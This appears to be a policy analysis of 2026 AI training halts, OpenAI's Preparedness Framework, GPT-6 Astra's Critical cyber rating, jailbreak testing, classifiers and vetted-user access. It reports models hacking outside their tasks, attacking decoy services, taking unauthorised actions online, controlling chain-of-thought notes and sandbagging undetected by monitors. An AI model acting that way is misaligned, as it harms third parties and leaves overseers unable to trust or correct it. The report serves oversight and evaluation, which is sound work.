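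Version 2 makes the answer less certain. Adding safeguards doesn't change a model's rating, so a Critical model stays Critical. Instead, OpenAI judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, separately for a particular deployment and for development, and it can reach different answers. The model on sale is finished, has learned to refuse dangerous requests, and runs behind classifiers. A model in a reinforcement learning run is still changing, often has tools, and may not yet have had all its safety training. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it is safe to sell the finished model but not yet safe to start the next run. It did something similar on 1 September, when it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release while still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

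The higher limit on training creates a presumption against selling a model whose training was halted, but the company can overcome it with evidence about safeguards. The presumption usefully puts the burden of proof on those who want to sell the model, but its weakness is that they present the proof to their own chief executive.

The presumption covers only halts triggered by a capability threshold. If an incident or a limit on pace triggers the halt, the model may never have come near the level at which deployment needs special safeguards. The presumption also works badly for a model already in service, because version 2 applies to new or changed deployments and has no rule for withdrawing an old one.

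Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the fewest specific deployment safeguards for AI self-improvement, the one field where internal use is the main danger. At the High capability level, the entry for self-improvement lists only security controls. The entry for cybersecurity adds safeguards against misuse before external deployment and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A general clause still obliges OpenAI to minimise the associated risks before it deploys any High model, including one that is High in self-improvement.

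Version 2 is also vague about what has to stop. The 2023 text barred further training of "that model". The 2025 text orders a halt to "further development" without specifying which models, so OpenAI could read it as covering Heron alone or Heron and every planned successor. It also drops the 2023 exception for training that improves safety. Read literally, it would stop OpenAI from teaching a Critical model to refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI can't have intended.

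### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause lets the company lower its own safeguard requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what existing models already pose.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must then avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, make a public acknowledgement, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, sharing information to support that claim.

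The public acknowledgement is the most useful of the three, since it gives outsiders something to dispute. The comparison with the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only partly does so. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards rate nine out of ten and a rival releases a model with safeguards rated five, OpenAI may drop to six. If the rival then drops to three, OpenAI may drop to four. OpenAI remains the more careful of the two throughout, but its safeguards have lost more than half their strength. An open-weight release makes the comparison almost meaningless, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the protections, so nearly any filter on a commercial service is stricter. Only the judgement about overall risk would then limit how far OpenAI could weaken its safeguards.

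The clause does not distinguish between misuse and misalignment, though the idea of marginal risk suits misuse much better. A criminal will choose the least protected model, so a second model with slightly better safeguards may add little danger. But a misaligned model is dangerous regardless of what other models do. If a rival's agents are breaking into hospitals, OpenAI's agents are no less likely to do the same, and weaker monitoring of them would add to the harm.

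The clause can also shorten a halt. It covers both High and Critical models and applies to whatever safeguards OpenAI requires in the field concerned. For a Critical model, those include the safeguards required before training resumes. A careless release by another company could therefore allow OpenAI to resume training a model that had become no safer since the halt.

When OpenAI released Astra, it relied on the claim that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, not on the clause. But that claim can also depend on what rivals do. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it assesses any deployment, including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. OpenAI does not have to disclose how much weight it gave that baseline.

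## What happened to the models when companies paused training in 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, and it kept selling its older models in the meantime. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, but only for models that customers did not yet have.

### From trigger to release

OpenAI first paused work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, not in response to Astra's test results. It paused its riskiest research runs, restored a more limited way of executing code, and then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. In early August a member of its technical staff told a security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

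The capability trigger came that same week, on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It said so publicly the next day. OpenAI continued internal work on Astra that met its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and paused the rest. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

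On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller ones went ahead. Some training and testing of Astra continued, but "a significant number of workloads" could not resume until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if its monitors raise a top-priority alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that work on customer-facing products continued and that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

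OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It said it had held back such runs "for future versions of Astra", so the longest delay affected Astra's successors. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

| Activity | Status between 7 August and 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | On hold until 28 August |
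| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued under new controls, with some experimental runs still on hold on 1 September |
| Internal work on Astra below the new security standard | Paused until it complied |
| Internal use of Astra with tools | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Work on customer-facing products | Continued |
| Sale of existing models | Continued |
| Sale of Astra | None until 3 September |

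During these weeks, customers used weaker models, chiefly Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September, OpenAI officials told reporters that Astra could spot more security flaws than the best OpenAI model then on sale, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026). OpenAI had rated Sol High, so the capability trigger gave the company no reason to withdraw Sol.

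After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI placed decoy services beside very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with commercial safeguards off, Sol attacked the decoys in more than half of the trials and Astra in none. During the halt, the public was therefore using Sol, which was less capable than Astra but more inclined to do what had caused the incident.

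OpenAI believes the safeguards its commercial models had at the time would have prevented the break-in. This is a reasonable basis for continuing to sell Sol, but that belief rests on tests OpenAI ran itself after the break-in.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

Two long experiments provide the best evidence. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Security experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that ran commands outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

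The other experiment used the kernel, or core, of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and built an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

The benchmark scores call for more caution. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting tested. But OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

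OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra's success rate on it was 31.5%. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family that OpenAI rates only High, had a success rate of 5.5%. Astra also found and used two flaws that the engine's maintainers did not know about. In another internal test, models tried to break into software similar to that containing OpenAI's own agents. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one.

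Irregular, a security company that tests AI systems, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The first route to a Critical rating requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. One browser and one operating system are hardly many, and Irregular's result also weighs against a Critical rating. OpenAI could have used this evidence to justify the lower rating of High for Astra. It deserves some credit for choosing the stricter rating, although by 1 September it had already decided that the rating need not prevent release.

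Two other tests published at release give the rating some support. Irregular also ran the models on ten long attack tasks in sandboxes without public internet access. Astra completed nine of the tasks at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed six. Astra's average success rate was 59%, up 32 percentage points. According to OpenAI, Irregular estimated that across all its tests, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

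The other test measured skill at reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. With four attempts at each of 262 challenges, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. The results of both tests show a large gain in skill, but they are weaker evidence for a Critical rating than a working attack on a hardened system.

Astra crossed only the cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI rated it High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. In one self-improvement test, Astra had to find and fix 41 real bugs that had each taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. It scored 78%, which was below the company's provisional mark for High. By OpenAI's measurements, the risk of a model speeding up the development of its successors did not warrant a halt.

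### A model that is harder to monitor

Much of OpenAI's new monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers or acts. On the day of release, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra writes shorter notes, and sometimes none, and has far more control over their content. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their notes, such as alternating capital and small letters. In notes of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a trivia question in its notes, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

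The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release, found that Astra could also do much more without notes. The institute put Astra's "time horizon" for mathematics without notes, the length of problem it can usually solve, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

A capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests behind it, so a model that deliberately did badly on a dangerous-capability test might never trigger a halt. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of coding tasks and hide it, and a monitor reading its notes caught none of the cases. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". There is no sign that Astra deliberately underperformed in its own capability tests, and it scored very highly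 on the cyber ones.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better aligned than its predecessor. Monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its notes also did much better than monitors with access only to the notes. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the decoy services, a monitor with access to both detected every attack.

The outside evidence on alignment is less reassuring. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK institute, Astra attacked open-source software outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Apollo Research found little misbehaviour, but did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence either way because Astra's outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

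OpenAI found that Astra's control over its notes grew during reinforcement learning, so this kind of training seems to make monitoring harder. Although better monitoring was one of the purposes of the halt, OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, for Astra's successors, before it understood the cause. It was still looking for the cause six days later, when it published the system card. OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not say what the limit was.

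### Did OpenAI keep to its policy?

OpenAI's policy required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the policy before any model reached that level, but no revised framework appeared before Astra's release. The rewrite was still in progress on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 1 September, the OpenAI post confirming Astra's rating still linked to the 2025 announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had warned that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

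OpenAI described the safeguards for this one model in a full internal report, rather than setting a general standard. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based partly on that report, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. OpenAI published a summary that left out details that might help attackers.

There is a good case that the rule worked. OpenAI acted on a doubt 25 days before it confirmed the rating. It accepted delays to its research, and it took on monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It restarted the large run only after new security requirements were in place, and it sold Astra only after testing the safeguards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In her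 view, pacing means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. If the safeguards were ready, a halt of a few weeks was long enough.

There is a case that the rule failed to constrain OpenAI. Version 2 calls for a halt to further development, but smaller runs and some work on Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI also restarted its largest run four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical, so the main part of the halt was over by the time the rule unquestionably applied. Within a month, the company decided both what safeguards Astra needed and that it had met those requirements. Because OpenAI had published no Critical standard, outsiders could not check its claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

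The rule worked much better for starting the halt than for ending it. A written threshold led OpenAI to stop valuable work before it was certain it had to, which is more than most voluntary policies achieve. But the decision to resume depended on OpenAI's opinion of its own safeguards, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. He also told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on "market pressures and how hard it is to verify alignment internally". A Critical standard published before the restart, even by a day, would have given outsiders a way to object.

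Later halts did not interrupt the use of Astra once it was on sale. On 29 September, while at least some of its own use of frontier models was on hold, OpenAI launched dots for customers. These are always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Two days later, OpenAI resumed the work it had halted in September. The launch was not necessarily inconsistent with the halt, because OpenAI attributed the halt to a different, internal model.

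A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by mid-November, when the research group Epoch AI (2026) compared it with Anthropic's best model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It too was apparently released under version 2 of the framework.

### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic disclosed its own pause around 1 September, when most of the work had already resumed. It had paused because of a series of incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. In one, an outside tester's misconfigured system gave the models internet access they were not supposed to have. In another, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

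Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own testing too. For several weeks, it also stopped training those models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Axios reported that some environments were still closed in September, awaiting manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused development of new features. OpenAI's disruption apparently did not affect its products in this way.

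Anthropic paused training on unreleased models. The pause did not cover Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, both of which customers were already using. Press accounts of the pause mention no withdrawal of either model, and customers went on using one that had misbehaved.

Anthropic could defend this in much the same way that OpenAI defended keeping Sol on sale. The models in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed were being tested without their normal cyber safeguards, and customers do not get them in that form. But besides a willingness to hack, Anthropic also found "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, which went on believing that it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). A classifier that blocks hacking would probably prevent the worst results of that error,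 but it would be less effective against an agent that deletes a customer's files because it has decided that they aren't real.

At the time, outsiders also knew more about OpenAI's actions than Anthropic's. OpenAI had a published threshold and announced its concern about Astra within a day. In February, Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause, so it had no rule to apply. In mid-August it argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page safety report. It had probably closed some of its training environments by then, but outsiders comparing the companies that week would have concluded that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

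Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed both pauses as a first step. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism applies to both companies, but more to Anthropic, because outsiders could not predict its pause from its policy or observe it as it happened.

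## Can filters and monitoring make such a model safe for the public?

OpenAI sells Astra to the public because it judged the model's safeguards good enough. Anthropic made the same judgement about Fable 5, which did not trigger a training halt but came with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Both sets of safeguards make misuse slow and expensive. That is probably enough when an attacker needs many successful requests or when someone can repair the damage afterwards, but nobody has shown that it is enough when one success could kill many people.

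### From refusals to rapid response

Developers first train the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attacks, in which other models try to get forbidden help from it. But these refusals depend on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate, so both companies add separate checks.

These safety classifiers work in two stages. A quick check screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more careful one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the quick check as a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, and the careful check as a separate language model. The system combines the two results before it blocks anything. Astra's classifiers can also interrupt an answer partway through. If they find signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user,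 runs a second check, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

Fable's fallback model at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice when it takes over. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic also restricted help with building frontier AI models, at first by making those answers worse without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Within days Anthropic had replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback.

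Falling back to a weaker model helps a customer more than a refusal does, but it is only as safe as the weaker model. Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because Opus 4.8 ends up doing them.

Some misuse becomes visible only over time, because a user can make several requests that each look acceptable and then combine the answers. OpenAI therefore monitors accounts as well as requests. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get closer monitoring, a ban, or a stricter version of Astra that refuses most security work with both offensive and defensive uses. OpenAI also lets firms that build products on its models label their end users, so that it can cut off one person without cutting off the firm's other users.

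Monitoring of tool use addresses a different danger, which is that Astra might do something its user never asked for. A monitor checks the model's working notes and actions, and can pause or end the task. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may then be able to review what happened and resume. Because the monitor runs while Astra works, a harmful action can be over before the monitor intervenes. It also can't automatically pause certain developer requests that aren't linked to earlier ones. The monitor relies partly on Astra's notes, and OpenAI found before release that Astra can control what it writes in those notes far better than its predecessor could.

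Data retention helps a developer find attacks that it missed at the time. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable and Mythos models, including traffic from business customers, and promised not to train models on the data. By September it had relaxed the rule. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer does any human review by default. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention, and so without this safeguard.

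The last safeguard is rapid response to new jailbreaks, and both companies have round-the-clock programmes for it. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Its example is one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Countermeasures at that stage are meant to limit an attack and can't prevent the first one.

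### How the companies tested their safeguards

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak test, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of prompts meant to get past its GPT models, then gave the prompts to each tested model with the production classifiers switched off. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so it is less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

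The gap between 91.5% and 59% probably overstates the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its older models. Customers face the classifiers as well, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed against the product. A fixed list of prompts is also a poor test of how the model handles an attacker who adapts. In another OpenAI test, attackers changed tactics over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra again did better than earlier models.

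OpenAI also attacked the model and its safeguards together. One part of this work used about 200,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks on the ExploitBench test, but new searches found methods that got the model to help develop attacks. OpenAI added countermeasures before release. Four outside firms then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked them. This is good evidence that casual attackers will fail. But OpenAI's own searches kept finding new methods, so patient outsiders will probably find another eventually.

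The biology results are less reassuring. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six of these requests still got some kind of answer, although SecureBio has noted that such answers vary widely in how dangerous they are. The share of harmless requests that Astra allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

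Anthropic's best-known result for Fable is a public contest with rewards for jailbreaks, which produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, contestants in the public part attacked Opus 4.8, protected by a similar set of filters, rather than Fable. They made about 100,000 attempts, from which Anthropic estimated the hours, and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A smaller private contest did use Fable, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Contestants could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block or automate their attacks through the API, but real attackers can at least automate theirs.

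Anthropic's automated attacker could spend up to 400 turns on a task and go back whenever a filter stopped it. It completed 5% of tasks against Fable, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, each with its standard safeguards. Most of the tasks were short and simple, and some had legitimate uses, so the 5% may look worse than it is. But the test used only one automated attacker, so it doesn't show how well Fable would hold up against a skilled team with a month to try.

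In another test, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody in this test tried to evade them. The model kept working until each attempt was flagged, and the results don't show how much of that work an attacker could have used.

The UK AI Security Institute provided the most independent evidence, which was also the least favourable. Within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a long one. Anthropic had said it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute cautioned that its results were interim and that its methods had needed a lot of adaptation, so the time it took is not a fair measure of how well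 Fable resists attack. The testers were still improving their attack when Anthropic released the model.

### The safety margin

A classifier can miss a harmful request or raise a false alarm by blocking a harmless one. A developer can reduce the misses by accepting more false alarms, deliberately blocking requests that resemble harmful ones but are probably harmless. These requests form the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a wide margin also protects against minor jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only the harmless requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones.

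Anthropic made Fable's margin much wider than in any earlier release. It blocked almost everything in biology, because harmful and useful work can look the same. A vaccine maker, for example, may have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block on the grounds that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. This argument is sound for programmers, who got Fable sooner, but biologists got Opus instead.

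Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but described Anthropic as consistent. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

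The filters and the 30-day rule also made the model harder to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers whose science questions went to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task, while the switch was recorded in a separate log. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests because the 30-day rule would have exposed its secret questions.

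Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions doesn't show how often false alarms occurred or which users they affected. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, it counts every fallback, including justified ones, so it is only an upper limit on total disruption. It is also an average, so a toxicologist might see a fallback in every session even if a novelist never sees one.

Anthropic widened the margin again before Fable returned from the suspension that followed a US government order in June. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests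 during routine programming. That figure covers only the reported technique, so it is not an estimate of how often Fable's filters stop new attacks.

Anthropic then began to reduce how often its filters intervened. In August it rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable could now answer people's questions about their symptoms or lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic cut cybersecurity interventions in its coding product by around 60% per session.

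Part of the 60% comes from a change of policy rather than a gain in accuracy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, though not develop attacks that use them, so most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do in June was allowed by September. The change is reasonable because people who have a program's source code are more often defending it than attacking it. But readers can't tell from a single percentage whether a false alarm rate fell because the classifier improved or because fewer things were forbidden.

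The loosened filters still seem to resist attacks. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also reports that the security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. The firm's testers produced a working attack in four sessions, but each time a weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

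### What a 99% filter lets through

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented.

The classifier blocks 99 of the 100 harmful requests. It also blocks 2% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or 199,998, so only about one blocked request in 2,000 is harmful. This happens because harmful requests are so rare, and it would happen with almost any realistic classifier. A single block is therefore very weak evidence against the person who triggered it, so a developer should look for patterns across an account before banning anyone.

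The developer can move the margin either way, or an attacker can find a way round it:

| Invented case | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter: 99% caught, 2% false alarms | 1 | 199,998 |
| Wider margin: 99.9% caught, 5% false alarms | 0.1 on average | 499,995 |
| Narrower margin: 95% caught, 0.3% false alarms | 5 | About 30,000 |
| Original filter, but every attacker has a universal jailbreak | Up to 100 | 199,998 |

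The first three rows assume that each attacker tries only once. If one person makes 100 attempts, and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. If the attacker can open 20 such accounts, they get 100 attempts again, and the chance returns to 63%. Even with a good classifier, the developer therefore needs to limit attempts per account and stop the same person from opening new accounts.

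Real attempts aren't independent, because a method that works once will often work again, and its inventor can share it. This matters more than any of the percentages. In the last row of the table, the filter still works as well as before against everyone else. An average catch rate measured before anyone found the jailbreak would not have revealed this weakness.

### Is it enough to make misuse slow and costly?

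OpenAI, like Anthropic, doesn't expect to stop every jailbreak. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and wants finding them to take attackers considerable time and effort. On this view, safeguards work if they delay attackers long enough for the developer to notice the attack and stop it before it succeeds.

OpenAI's case is most persuasive for a beginner trying to make a known pathogen. A beginner would probably need tailored help with one problem after another, so a single answer that gets past the filters would achieve little, and the repeated requests would give the developer many chances to notice. The laboratory work also takes time, during which someone can review stored conversations and alert the authorities.

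The case for relying on filters and monitoring is weaker for the dangers that would halt training. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology involves an expert seeking help with a new pathogen. Experts need less guidance and might lack only one good design. OpenAI is still working out what safeguards a model at that level would need. In cybersecurity, its list of catastrophes includes an attack that spreads by itself through widely used systems. Such an attack could do its damage well before a rapid-response team had trained a new classifier, though people could repair the software afterwards.

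It also matters who decides that a safeguard has failed. Soon after Fable's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from it about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, because a real one would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can get it.

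A shared severity scale is clearly better than arguing over each case, and it would have helped in June. But counting ease of discovery toward severity can understate the danger of a jailbreak. Anthropic now reports that it has found no jailbreak of critical severity, which it describes as one that is universal, easy to turn into an attack and easy to discover. A universal jailbreak known only to one government's hackers might not qualify, because hardly anyone else could obtain it, even though those hackers may be the people with the skill and patience to use it.

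On the published evidence, OpenAI had a reasonable case for selling Astra to the public with filters. Astra was Critical only in cybersecurity, where defenders can repair flaws, and the four outside firms that tried to jailbreak it found nothing that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The same filters would not justify selling the public a model that was Critical in biology. If a developer sold one anyway, it should at least block the whole subject, as Anthropic nearly did in June, because a classifier can detect a question about viruses far more reliably than a bad motive. Even then, a single universal jailbreak would let everyone who had it get around the block.

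## How do vetted-user programmes work?

A vetted-user programme switches off some of a model's safety filters for people the developer has checked. The model's weights usually stay the same. For example, when Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards from a security team's requests, the team gets Claude Mythos 5 instead of Claude Fable 5.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra under standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small working attack that proves a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two access tiers for security work, it completed 92%. OpenAI also reports that the figure for authorised mock attacks rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

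Switching off filters doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training. For the most sensitive requests, such as getting round a login, OpenAI trains separate models and offers them through its upper tier, Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is built on GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed 95% of such requests, while Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2%. A developer can switch off filters during a training halt, but making a cyber variant requires further training, which adds to the dangerous ability.

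### From application to removal

Suppose a six-person firm tests the security of hospital networks and wants to use Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three access tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. The middle tier, Red Team Access, covers authorised break-in attempts, so it is the one the firm needs. The highest, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks that link banks.

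The firm applies through a web portal with its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying must be ready to show a government photo ID. Because the firm is small, it must also show that it registered at least a year ago, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Anthropic aims to answer in two weeks but is currently taking longer.

The firm must also attest to its own security. Anthropic's software enforces some of the requirements, such as a ban on API keys, but Anthropic's guide describes no inspection for others, such as background checks on staff.

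An approved firm may use the model only on its own systems. It needs a second approval to test someone else's network, such as a hospital's, and the hospital may receive a finished report but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and physical damage. OpenAI similarly bars members from reselling access or building it into products for their customers, although it can approve partners to do so through a separate programme.

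Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, and by default its staff review requests that automated systems flag. But customers who already have an exemption can join without any data retention. This protects confidential work but weakens monitoring of some of the users with the fewest filters.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

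The companies document their entry requirements well, but not what happens afterwards. Neither company's guide gives the number of applicants refused or members removed, says how often staff examine an approved member's work, or offers an appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI lists the factors it considers, including an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity generally, but not how it weighs them. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, an existing member describes passing the identity check on a new account and then seeing a message that either the check had failed or the account was ineligible. The message gave that person no way to know what to correct, though one complaint doesn't show how common this is.

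### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first programme for Mythos was much smaller and didn't take open applications. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview had not triggered a training halt, but Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release.

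Eleven outside partners received access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

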